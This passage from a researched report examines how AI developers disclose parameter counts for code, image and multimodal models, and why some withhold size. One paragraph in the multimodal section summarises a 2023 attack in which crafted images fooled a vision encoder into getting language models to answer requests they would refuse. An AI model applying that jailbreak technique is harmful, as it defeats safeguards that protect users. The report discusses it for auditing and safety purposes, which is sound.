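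Besides the two headline figures, the report describes a mixture-of-experts model that compresses its keys and values, and says that Cursor updated all the parameters during reinforcement learning instead of adding a small adapter. Cursor also trained extra prediction layers like DeepSeek-V3's, but describes them without giving a parameter count. It gives 1.04 trillion parameters for both Kimi K2.5 and the finished Composer 2, so that figure probably excludes the extra layers. If they were as large as DeepSeek's, they would add about 1%.

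Cursor's launch post for its next model, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, does name the base, Kimi K2.5, and states that Composer 2 used the same one. The post refers to "the 1T model" only in passing, in a discussion of training speed, so a customer who wants the active parameter count has to find the earlier report.

### What became of the 1.5-trillion-parameter model

The Composer 2.5 post also announced that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, the business name of Elon Musk's company xAI. At a company conference in June 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said the model had 1.5 trillion parameters, was training on more than 100,000 GPUs and would come out within weeks, according to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports a claim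 from the same event that the model matched Opus and GPT in size. Outsiders couldn't check this claim because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish those sizes.

The model appears to have become Grok 4.5, which the two companies released on 8 July. The partners, the timing and the shift from coding to general work all fit. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls the model a mixture of experts and places it in a different "weight class" from Composer 2.5, but gives no size for either. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, has 28 pages, mostly test results, and gives neither size nor architecture.

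A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) repeated the figure, introducing Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 and the latest release in a "1.5T-scale model family." This is the best evidence that Grok 4.5 was the model Truell had previewed, and it comes from the developer in writing. The disclosure is still loose, because "scale" leaves room for rounding, the figure describes a family instead of a version, and it comes without an active parameter count.

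The Grok family's active parameter count is undisclosed and could fall within a wide range. Composer 2 uses about 3% of its parameters on each token, and the smaller Qwen3-Coder uses about 11%. If the Grok family fell between them, it would use about 46 billion to 160 billion parameters per token. Prices don't narrow this range reliably. At launch, Grok 4.5 cost four times as much as Composer 2.5 for input and 2.4 times as much for output, while its total size was only about 1.4 times as large. More active parameters, a higher margin or both could explain the difference.

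The Grok 4.6 card is vague about the model's size but more informative about its origins. It names Grok 4.5 as the model that Grok 4.6 extends and discloses that Grok 4.5 models generated some of the training examples.

Before the launch, Musk said Grok 4.7 would have 2.1 trillion parameters and expected it to be slightly slower to serve, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 4.7 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes the model only as "a new, larger base model than Grok 4.6", served at the same speed. The two accounts are compatible on size, but a customer who wanted the parameter count would have to find Musk's post and trust that nothing had changed before release.

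Information about these models is also more scattered than it was for StarCoder. Both companies describe the Grok models as joint work, but each publishes its own documents. Cursor's launch post for Grok 4.5 gives the type of architecture, and SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 gives the approximate size. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026), so Cursor and SpaceXAI now have the same owner. One joint report, like BigCode's, would save readers from having to piece together facts from both companies' pages.

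### What a code model's report needs beyond one number

The disclosures so far compare as follows, with total parameters first and active parameters second for the mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Date | Figures disclosed | Architecture disclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | July 2021 | 12M to 12B | GPT-3 design | Chen and colleagues |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 15.5B | Full design | *StarCoder* |
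| Code Llama | August 2023 | 7B, 13B and 34B; 70B added later | Llama 2 design, with changes | *Code Llama* |
| Qwen3-Coder | July 2025 | 480B and 35B; 30.5B and 3.3B | Layers, heads and experts; the rest in configuration files | Alibaba's model cards |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | 1.04T and 32B | Mixture of experts on a named base | Cursor |
| Composer 2.5 | By May 2026 | "1T", in passing | Same base as Composer 2 | Cursor |
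| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | None at launch | Mixture of experts | Cursor |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | "1.5T-scale" family | Extends Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI |

The most useful addition to a size figure is the name and version of the base model. Readers can then look up details that the new report leaves out, such as the number of layers and experts. They can also see whether two competing products are built on the same model and might therefore share its weaknesses. A developer that trained its model from scratch should say so, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it used a base model.

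A report also has to link the size it discloses to the model customers use. The Codex paper did this well by noting that Copilot ran on a different model. Composer 2.5 comes in a standard and a faster version, which Cursor describes as equally intelligent. That suggests the same parameters on faster or less crowded hardware, but a smaller or more heavily quantized model could also be faster, so it would help if Cursor stated which is the case. Cursor's training report does disclose that the experts ran at 4-bit precision in the forward pass during reinforcement learning, to match the precision on the machines generating the answers.

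Many coding products use a large model to carry out whole tasks and a small one to complete the line a programmer is typing, because completions have to appear almost instantly. Cursor's completion feature, Tab, has its own model, which Composer 2's figures don't cover. Composer 2 can also search a codebase by meaning, which usually requires another small neural network to turn code into lists of numbers. The Index's rules list this kind of retriever as an example of a separate component. Composer 2 also summarizes its own long sessions, but the main model writes those summaries, so they need no extra entry.

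For Composer 2, a complete entry might read: "Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. We trained it from Kimi K2.5 and updated every parameter. The total excludes the layers that predict extra tokens, which have [number] parameters. The standard and fast versions use the same parameters at [number] bits each. Tab and code search use separate models, with [number] and [number] parameters." Cursor has already published the facts in the first two sentences and would need only a few more numbers to complete the rest.

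## How have developers of multimodal models disclosed the size of each part?

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of content, such as text and images. Developers often build one by joining networks that they or others trained separately, and many advertise only the size of the largest network. Readers who mistake that figure for the size of the whole model can underestimate the memory the model needs by a quarter or more.

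### Image generators

Most open-weight image generators have three main parts, which work in sequence:

1. A text encoder turns the user's request into lists of numbers.
2. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by those numbers. It usually works on a compressed version of the picture.
3. An image decoder expands the compressed version into pixels.

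The decoder normally comes with a matching image encoder, which compresses pictures for training and for editing. The pair is called an autoencoder.

A parameter in the denoising network takes up as much memory as one in the text encoder but requires far more computation. If the generator takes 50 steps, the denoising network runs at least 50 times per picture, while the text encoder and decoder run about once each. A customer therefore can't work out how fast the generator will be from a single total parameter count.

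A single total also doesn't show how much of the model is devoted to understanding the request. Google's 2022 paper on Imagen, an image generator that works directly on pixels, listed a text encoder with 4.6 billion parameters, a main denoising network with 2 billion, and two networks with 600 million and 400 million that enlarge the picture. The text encoder therefore had about 60% of the 7.6 billion parameters. Google found that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures' realism and their match to the request more than enlarging the denoising network did.

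### Models that read images

Models that answer questions about pictures tend to have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector converts these lists into a form the language model can use. The language model then processes them along with the user's text and writes the answer.

Google's report on Gemma 3, an open-weight family from March 2025, gives separate counts for the vision encoder, the embedding parameters and the rest:

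| Model | Vision encoder | Embedding parameters | Other parameters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 417M | 675M | 3,209M | 4.3B |
| Gemma 3 12B | 417M | 1,012M | 10,759M | 12.2B |
| Gemma 3 27B | 417M | 1,416M | 25,600M | 27.4B |

All three models use the same vision encoder, the part that first processes the picture. A customer who replaces the 4B model with the 27B model gets a much larger language model, but if the 4B model fails because the encoder loses fine print, the 27B model may fail for the same reason.

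The breakdown also makes it possible to estimate the cost of reading a picture. Gemma 3 resizes a picture to 896 × 896 pixels, and its encoder processes this as 4,096 patches. The model then condenses the result to 256 tokens for the language model. At two operations per parameter, the encoder needs

2 × 417 million × 4,096 ≈ 3.4 trillion operations,

and the language part of the 4B model needs

2 × 3,209 million × 256 ≈ 1.6 trillion.

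The encoder has a tenth of the 4B model's parameters but accounts for about two-thirds of this computation. In the 27B model, it has 1.5% of the parameters and accounts for about a fifth of the computation. These estimates leave out the comparisons between patches, which would raise the encoder's share.

A smaller vision encoder can outperform a larger one. In a 2024 Hugging Face study of design choices for multimodal models, an encoder with about 400 million parameters scored 0.5 points higher than one roughly ten times its size when paired with the same language model. Switching to a better language model of the same size raised the average score by 5.1 points, while the best change of encoder raised it by 3.3. Disclosing an encoder's name can therefore be more useful than disclosing its parameter count, because readers can look up how well the encoder performs.

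Naming the vision encoder also matters for safety. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, made harmless-looking pictures that the vision encoder represented much like harmful ones. When paired with an innocent-looking question, the pictures got language models to give answers they would normally refuse. The researchers needed access only to the encoder, which was public. An auditor who knows which encoder a product uses can test for this weakness, but an attacker can use the same information to exploit it.

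### Stable Diffusion 2 in the 2023 Index

Bommasani and colleagues gave Stability AI five out of six points (83%) for the basic facts about Stable Diffusion 2. Meta's Llama 2 and Hugging Face's BLOOMZ both got 100%. The score alone doesn't show which point Stability AI missed. But if only two developers earned the size point that year, they must have been Meta and Hugging Face, so Stability AI missed that one and earned the points for components and architecture.

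In that case, releasing the weights was not enough to earn the point for size, though the scores don't show why.

The count itself is not difficult. Stable Diffusion 2 has a denoising network with 865 million parameters and an autoencoder with about 84 million. Its text encoder comes from a public model called OpenCLIP and has 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 49,408. The formula for a standard transformer gives

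12 × 24 × 1,024² + 49,408 × 1,024 ≈ 353 million.

Stable Diffusion 2 uses the output of its text encoder's second-to-last layer, so the last layer does not affect the image. Without that layer, the encoder has 340 million parameters. A developer could defend including or excluding the layer, but rounding to one significant figure widens the gap, because the count becomes 400 million with the layer and 300 million without it.

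Here are the counts for Stable Diffusion 2, its predecessor and its successor, SDXL:

| Part | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 860M | 865M | 2,567M |
| Text encoder or encoders | 123M | 340M | 817M |
| Autoencoder | 84M | 84M | 84M |
| Sum | 1,067M | 1,289M | 3,468M |

Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2, the text encoder almost tripled in size while the other parts hardly changed. In *A Deep Dive Into Stable Diffusion and Other Leading Text-to-Image Models*, Mai, Park and colleagues describe both versions as belonging to a family of "1B-parameter" models. That total is correct to one significant figure, but a researcher who relied on it to explain why the two versions respond differently to the same prompt would miss the growth of the text encoder.

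For the 2024 Index, Stability AI chose a different flagship, Stable Video Diffusion. Bommasani and colleagues report that the company's score for basic facts rose by 17 percentage points. That takes it from 83% to 100%, so the company must have earned the point for size. It also made significant changes to the video model's card during the scoring process.

Stability AI built its video model on the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 865 million parameters. It added 656 million parameters in layers that keep successive frames consistent, bringing the network's total to 1,521 million. Readers can see from this breakdown how much of the network deals with motion and where the rest came from.

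### Four sizes for SDXL

Stability AI released SDXL in July 2023, and its size can be given in at least four ways, depending on which parts are counted. *SDXL* (2023) reports 2.6 billion parameters for the denoising network and 817 million for the two text encoders together. The released files also contain an autoencoder with 84 million parameters, which brings the base model to about 3.5 billion. The 2.6 billion figure therefore leaves out about a quarter of the base model.

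Stability AI's launch announcement for SDXL gave 3.5 billion parameters for the base model and 6.6 billion for the base and refinement models together. The base model can pass its compressed picture to the refinement model, which improves the details before the decoder produces the final image.

That larger total appears to count some parts twice. At two bytes per parameter, the files for the two models take up 6.94 and 6.08 gigabytes, which means about 3.47 and 3.04 billion parameters. But the refinement model uses the larger of the base model's two text encoders, with about 695 million parameters, and the same autoencoder. The number of distinct parameters is therefore

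3.47 + 3.04 − 0.695 − 0.084 ≈ 5.7 billion.

The 2.6 billion figure is the best guide to how much computation each step of the base model takes, and the 3.5 billion figure indicates how much memory the base model needs. The 6.6 billion figure applies when a machine loads both files in full, and the 5.7 billion figure applies if the software shares the parts the files have in common.

In *SDXL*, people preferred the base model's pictures to those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, and adding the refinement model improved the result further. If a report gave the best score next to the base model's size, readers would think that 3.5 billion parameters were enough to achieve it, when it took 5.7 billion.

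### Llama 3's vision layers

Connectors range from a few million parameters to about 100 billion. Gemma 3's connector is at the small end because it is essentially a single matrix that converts lists of 1,152 numbers to the width of the language model. The 27B model has a width of 5,376, so its connector has about 6 million parameters.

Meta took a different approach in the vision experiments in its July 2024 paper on Llama 3. It kept the language model's parameters fixed and inserted a new layer after every fourth existing one. The new layers use cross-attention, which lets the text tokens draw information from the encoded image. Meta reported that these layers added about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model. The vision encoder had only 850 million.

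The architecture explains why the connector is so large. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which leaves room for 31 new ones at this spacing. If each has the same width and the same kind of feed-forward network as an ordinary layer, the count is:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 16,384² | 0.54B |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.03B |
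| Feed-forward network | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62B |
| One new layer | | 3.19B |
| All 31 new layers | | 98.8B |

The result agrees with Meta's figure. Over four-fifths of the added parameters are in feed-forward networks, so the term "cross-attention layers" is slightly misleading.

With vision, Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model would have about 506 billion parameters. If a report gave only the total, readers would think the language model was a quarter larger than it is. Reporting only the language model's size would leave out about 200 gigabytes of weights at 16-bit precision.

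Customers encountered the same problem in September 2024, when Meta released two smaller models with this design as Llama 3.2. The 90B version has 88.8 billion parameters, of which about 70 billion are the unchanged weights of Llama 3.1 70B and the other 18 billion or so are for vision. Text-only requests can skip the vision parameters, so a customer with no pictures to process would gain nothing from choosing the "90B" model over the 70B one. A clear size entry for this design would give separate parameter counts for text alone and for text with pictures.

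### Releases from 2025 and 2026

Recent image and video generators often use an entire language model as their text encoder, so the parameter count usually quoted leaves out more than it did for Stable Diffusion. Alibaba's Qwen-Image, from August 2025, is widely described as a 20-billion-parameter model. Its technical report gives the size of every part: 20 billion parameters for the denoising network, 7 billion for the text encoder, 54 million for the image encoder and 73 million for the decoder, or about 27 billion in total.

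Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] in November 2025 as a 32-billion-parameter model. The company also stated that it pairs this model with a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that processes the user's prompt. The 32-billion figure covers only 57% of the two models' combined 56 billion parameters.

Developers have reasonable grounds for leaving the text encoder out of the headline parameter count. It is often another company's model, while the denoising network is usually the part they trained themselves. The encoder also runs only once per request, so a user short of memory can unload it before denoising starts. But the user still has to download and store it, and a customer comparing FLUX.2 with Qwen-Image needs to know that one has a much larger text encoder than the other.

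Lightricks, an Israeli software company, broke down the size of LTX-2, which generates video with sound, by type of output. Its January 2026 paper describes a denoising network with 14 billion parameters for video and 5 billion for audio. The headline total of 19 billion excludes the text encoder, Gemma 3 12B, which reads the request. Google puts the language part of Gemma 3 12B at 11.8 billion parameters, so readers can work out a total of about 31 billion for the main parts.

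Total and active parameters can also mean something different in a video generator. Alibaba's Wan2.2 has two denoising networks with about 14 billion parameters each, one for the early steps, when the video is mostly noise, and one for the later steps. Alibaba describes the pair as a mixture of experts with 27 billion total parameters and 14 billion active per step. A language model needs all its experts available for every token, but Wan2.2 switches networks only once per video, so a machine can hold one network in memory at a time. A report on such a model should explain what triggers the switch, because this determines how much memory the user needs.

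Among models that read images, Gemma 3 has a fuller size breakdown than Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot's card for Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, still includes the essentials. It lists a vision encoder with 400 million parameters as well as the total of 1 trillion. The encoder is only 0.04% of the model, too little to affect a rounded total, so readers can't work out its size from the total alone.

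These releases compare as follows:

| Model | Headline size | Parts with a published count | Main omission from the headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | Vision encoder, embeddings, everything else | None |
| Qwen-Image | 20B | All | The 7B text encoder |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 32B | Denoising network, text encoder | The 24B text encoder |
| LTX-2 | 19B | Video and audio parts of the denoising network | A text encoder of about 12B |
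| Kimi K2.5 | 1T | Total, active parameters, vision encoder | None large enough to matter |

All five models are open-weight, so outsiders can calculate any missing sizes from the model files. The published counts save them that work and show how the developer divides the model.

### A breakdown that software can read

A developer can also publish the breakdown as a small data file. AIST-87M, an open-weight model for text, images and audio, comes with one that lists six parts and a total:

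| Part | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | 22,861,056 | 26.2% |
| Image encoder | 8,434,512 | 9.7% |
| Audio encoder | 19,886,566 | 22.8% |
| Image projection | 12,306,560 | 14.1% |
| Audio projection | 12,306,560 | 14.1% |
| Text projection | 11,323,520 | 13.0% |
| Total | 87,118,774 | |

The six counts add up exactly to the total. A projection converts an encoder's output to another form, much as a connector does. The three projections contain 41% of the parameters, and the image projection is larger than the image encoder, which the name "87M" does not show.

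A program can check the addition in such a file, and a researcher could collect hundreds of them without reading hundreds of reports. The format would work equally well for a model a thousand times larger. Comparing models, though, would require developers to agree on names for the parts. The label for AIST-87M's audio encoder, for example, includes the abbreviation "mn20", which readers have to look up elsewhere. The file also has no field for the number of times each part runs, which is needed to estimate how much computation an image generator uses.

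### Midjourney and Gemini

The makers of the best-known closed models publish much less. Midjourney's image generator had more than 16 million users by July 2023. Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report*, which covers Midjourney V7, records that the company did not disclose the model's components, size or architecture. The Index team compiled that report itself because Midjourney did not submit one.

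The team had difficulty identifying even V7's inputs and outputs. It listed text and images as inputs and images as outputs, but added that V7 might also accept audio and produce text, because the product has a voice mode and a conversational mode. Midjourney could provide both modes by connecting V7 to a separate speech recognizer and chatbot. A list of components would have shown whether V7 itself has these abilities.

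Midjourney announced that the time to generate a picture with V7 had fallen from 36 to 22 seconds in fast mode and from 13 to 9 seconds in turbo mode. These figures don't reveal the cause. A smaller denoising network, fewer steps, quantization or better hardware could each produce the same improvement, and some of these changes could also alter the pictures.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that Google submitted its own report on Gemini 2.5 for the 2025 Index and scored zero on basic properties. Google has disclosed elsewhere that Gemini 2.5 is a mixture-of-experts transformer with built-in support for text, images and audio, but it gave no parameter count for the whole model or any part. Three years earlier, it had published the size of all four networks in Imagen. Imagen was a research project that Google did not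 release to the public at the time, whereas Gemini is a commercial product, so competition probably explains the difference more than any technical difficulty in counting parameters.

### Models trained as one network

Developers can report the size of each component only if a model has separate components. They increasingly train a single network on text, images and sometimes audio from the start, an approach often called native multimodality. Most of the network's parameters may then process every kind of content, in which case a count of "image parameters" would be meaningless.

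The US company Adept chose Fuyu-8B, an open-weight model, as its flagship for the 2024 Index, where Bommasani and colleagues list it as a model that accepts text and images and produces text. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder. Adept describes it as a decoder-only transformer that receives the patches of an image row by row, with a special token marking the end of each row.

The configuration file shows how little of Fuyu-8B is specific to images. The model has 36 layers, a width of 4,096, a vocabulary of 262,144 and separate input and output tables. Each patch is 30 × 30 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 2,700 numbers, and one matrix converts these to the model's width:

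| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer layers | 12 × 36 × 4,096² | 7,248M |
| Input and output tables | 2 × 262,144 × 4,096 | 2,147M |
| Patch matrix | 2,700 × 4,096 | 11M |
| Sum | | 9,406M |

Only 0.1% of the model's parameters are used exclusively for images. The total parameter count is well above the 8 billion in the model's name, mostly because of the large vocabulary. A transparency report should list this model as one component, and the size entry needs only the total and the usual embedding count.

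A user still could not tell from that entry how much computation a picture requires, because Fuyu-8B uses more tokens for larger pictures. A picture of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels becomes 64 × 36 = 2,304 patches plus 36 end-of-row tokens, and all of them pass through every layer. At Gemma 3's resolution of 896 × 896, Fuyu-8B would need about 930 tokens, whereas Gemma 3's language model receives 256. A report on a single-network model should therefore give the number of tokens per picture, or per second of audio or video, at a stated resolution.

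Many models described as native still have some separate parts. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, from September 2025, interprets and generates pictures with one mixture-of-experts network, which has 80 billion total parameters and about 13 billion active ones. It also uses a vision encoder to interpret pictures and an autoencoder to convert them to and from pixels. The developer can list these parts separately and describe the rest as shared. "Native" refers to how the developer trained the model, so it isn't a reason to leave separate parts out of the disclosure.

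Some networks also divide their parameters by task inside each layer. ByteDance's BAGEL, from May 2025, has two sets of transformer parameters, one for understanding text and pictures and the other for generating pictures. Both sets share an attention step, so information passes between them throughout the model. Each token uses 7 billion of the model's 14 billion parameters. Listing the two sets as separate networks would misrepresent this design, but the developer can still state how many parameters each kind of token uses.

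For a mixture-of-experts model without a fixed division between modalities, the developer could measure which experts the router selects for text and for images. The results would depend on the test material, and an expert that handles mostly images may still matter for text. They would be a useful supplement if the developer named the test material, but they couldn't replace an exact count of total, active and modality-specific parameters.

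## Why do some developers withhold size, and can outsiders estimate it?

In 2020 OpenAI published the sizes of eight versions of GPT-3. It released GPT-4 in 2023 without a parameter count, and the other leading developers of closed models now withhold theirs too. They have stronger reasons to withhold a detailed architecture than a total parameter count, which outsiders can estimate, though often only to within a factor of about three.

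### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), covers eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each, it lists the number of layers, the width, the number and size of the attention heads, and two training settings. It also states that OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens. The largest model has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the standard formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. An embedding table for 50,257 tokens adds 0.6 billion, for a total within 0.3% of the published figure.

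OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 only as a Transformer-style model trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with human feedback. OpenAI withheld further details of the "architecture (including model size)", hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" but did not explain how either concern applied to a parameter count.

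OpenAI did publish relative figures for compute. It showed that it could predict GPT-4's final error rate from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it plotted the results on a scale where GPT-4's compute was 1. Readers could see how much less compute the test models used, but not the absolute compute or size of any model.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the new policy in an interview with The Verge. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*, he said the priority at first was to stay ahead of competitors. timboucher.ca's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article* quotes his safety argument from the same interview, that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to be so open because AI would one day be so powerful that "it just does not make sense to open-source". This is a reason not to give people a model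 or the means to build one, but it doesn't obviously apply to stating the model's size.

Critics objected at the time, though not mainly about size. A copy of the Verge article on downes.ca quotes Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data. Others in the article said that secrecy made it harder to develop safeguards against the threats such systems pose.

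In their answers for the 2025 Index, Google and Anthropic gave commercial reasons for withholding information.

### What could a rival learn?

From a model's total parameter count, a rival can work out how much memory it needs, but not how the developer arranged the parameters or what data it trained them on. GPT-3 and BLOOM are almost the same size, at 175 and 176 billion parameters, but GPT-3 has 96 layers and BLOOM has 70 wider ones.

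The parameter count was probably most valuable in March 2023, when it would have shown how far OpenAI had scaled up to reach abilities that few others could match. It would be less surprising now. AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) lists two Chinese models with 1.6 trillion parameters and reports that several other Chinese developers have passed a trillion. These developers would learn little from hearing that a leading American model also has trillions.

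The active parameter count is more sensitive, because it determines most of the computation per token. Rivals who know that number and the price of the service can estimate the developer's profit margin, and so how far they could undercut the price.

Google also has good reason to worry that compute and parameter figures together could give away its approach. Suppose a developer discloses that it used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. By the 6ND rule, a rival can divide the compute by six times the parameter count and estimate that the developer used about 50 trillion training tokens. The amount of training data is one of the details developers guard most closely, and neither figure alone would have revealed it. A developer with this worry could still publish its parameter count and withhold its compute.

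Architectural details can be much more valuable than either count. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, tested a new way of passing information between a transformer's layers. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, a model with this design matched a standard one while using 20% less training compute. A company that spends heavily on training has an obvious reason to keep such a design secret.

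Moonshot published the method anyway, but it also releases its weights, and anyone with the weights and the code to run them can see the design. A developer that keeps its weights private reveals more by describing its architecture, so Moonshot's openness doesn't show that OpenAI gains nothing from secrecy.

### Does disclosure make misuse easier?

Disclosing a model's parameter count does not give anyone the means to misuse it, because misuse requires the model's weights or access to a service that runs it.

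The best safety argument for withholding a model's size is that publishing it shows roughly how much a group would have to invest to reach a given level of ability. This could indirectly help a careless or hostile group plan, or persuade it that the goal is affordable. Publishing size could also encourage developers to race each other to larger models. The argument is somewhat stronger when a developer is well ahead of everyone else, and it applies more to training compute and detailed architecture than to total parameter count.

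The argument that disclosing a model's size could help hostile groups was also more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. BLOOM was then one of the largest open-weight models. Such groups can now download far more capable models, along with their full designs, so learning a closed model's size would add little.

Withholding a model's size has not prevented security concerns. AsiaOne reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 because of such concerns, although Anthropic had not disclosed their parameter counts.

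### Kimi K3 and its headline number

Some developers advertise size. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 as the world's first open "3T-class model". In the launch post, it also said that its Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months (Kimi, 2026).

A developer could report 2.8 trillion parameters as 3 trillion under the Index's rule of one significant figure. This would add 200 billion parameters, more than BLOOM has in total.

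The headline could easily mislead readers about K3's quality. Moonshot said that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and claimed it was second only to Claude Fable 5, which would place it above the larger K3. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, cautioned in AsiaOne's report that scale doesn't guarantee the best performance.

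Parameter counts can mislead people, but withholding them is a poor remedy. If a developer publishes the total and active parameter counts together with test results, readers are less likely to confuse size with ability.

Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 stated that the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token but gave no active parameter count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the count as undisclosed and estimated it at 50 billion, which is 16/896 of the model's 2.8 trillion total parameters. Moonshot then released the weights with a model card that lists 104 billion active parameters, more than twice the estimate.

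The card's architecture table shows where the other parameters are. Each expert works on lists of 3,584 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072, and 92 of the 93 layers have experts. If each expert has the three matrices usual in designs of this type, the count is:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One expert, over all layers | 92 × 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 | 3.04B |
| The 16 experts chosen for a token | 16 × 3.04B | 48.6B |
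| Everything else that a token uses | 104B − 48.6B | 55.4B |
| All 896 experts | 896 × 3.04B | 2,723B |
| Whole model | 2,723B + 55.4B | 2,778B |

The sum rounds to the advertised 2.8 trillion parameters. The 50-billion estimate was close for the selected experts but left out the attention layers, the two shared experts and other parts that every token uses. The omitted parts hold only 2% of the model's parameters but more than half of its active parameters.

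Moonshot emphasized that K3 uses a smaller share of its experts, but K3 activates a larger share of its parameters for each token than Kimi K2.5 does (3.7% compared with 3.1%). K3 has 2.7 times as many total parameters as K2.5 and does about 3.3 times as much computation per token.

Disclosing K3's size also helped potential users judge whether they could host it. K3 stores its weights at about 4 bits each, so its 2.8 trillion parameters need at least 1.4 terabytes of memory. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators. A university without that hardware could rule out hosting K3 from the launch post alone.

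### Estimates from training records

When a developer withholds its model's size, an analyst can sometimes estimate the active parameter count with the 6ND rule, which requires knowing the training compute and the number of training tokens. Epoch AI has two ways to estimate compute when the developer doesn't report it.

One method estimates training compute from the hardware used and how long it ran, as in the earlier check on DeepSeek-V3. For ImageGPT, an early image model, OpenAI reported training compute equivalent to one Nvidia chip running for about 2,500 days. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak of 125 trillion operations per second, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At 50%, the upper end of the usual range for large training runs, the estimate would be two-thirds higher.

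Outsiders can also infer a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each of many tests, and uses the curves to estimate the compute of a model whose developer hasn't disclosed it. It prefers to compare models trained with similar efficiency, because a better training method would otherwise look like more compute.

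Either way, the analyst still needs a token count to estimate size from compute. If the compute estimate could be off by a factor of two and the token estimate by a factor of three, the size estimate could be off by a factor of six.

Epoch AI's 90% range for a database entry can be as wide as a factor of 31 either way. It reflects whichever is least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and amount of data. An entry can therefore have a wide range even when the developer has published the exact parameter count.

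Early guesses about GPT-4's size depended heavily on the assumed architecture. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used OpenAI's plot of error against relative compute and the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues. For a dense model, these suggested about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens, roughly 60 times the data available for GPT-3. The paper found it unclear where so much data could have come from, and considered a mixture of experts more realistic, with about 2 trillion tokens and 1.1 trillion parameters, about one-fifteenth of the dense model's parameter count.

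A leaked figure for GPT-4 falls between the two estimates. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* mentions reports of 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI has not confirmed that number, so we can't use it to tell which method was closer.

### Speed and price

A server has to read a model's active parameters from memory each time it runs the model to produce a token, so its output speed limits how many active parameters the model can have. Suppose a server can read 24 terabytes per second and produces 100 tokens per second for one user. It can read at most 240 gigabytes per token, which is 240 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 480 billion at 4 bits. If a small draft model lets the server produce two tokens per reading on average, the 4-bit limit doubles to 960 billion.

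This limit can be far above the true count. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives K3's speed as 62 tokens per second. At that speed, a model running on the same imaginary server, at 4 bits and without a draft model, could have up to 774 billion active parameters, about seven times K3's actual 104 billion. Analysts therefore also have to guess how efficiently the provider uses its hardware.

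Price is another clue to size, because a provider usually has to charge more for a model that costs more to run. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti) compared input prices with parameter counts for models of known size and found that the two tend to rise together. Discounts and profit margins weaken the link for any single model.

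Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used serving speeds and prices to guess the size of closed models. According to The Decoder, the estimates were about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both far below the rumored size of GPT-4. These figures are old, but they were useful evidence against the belief that each new flagship model must be larger than the last.

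### Traces in a model's outputs

Some services used to return detailed scores for possible next tokens along with the text. Those scores contain information about the model's width, because the model computes them from a list of numbers whose length equals the width.

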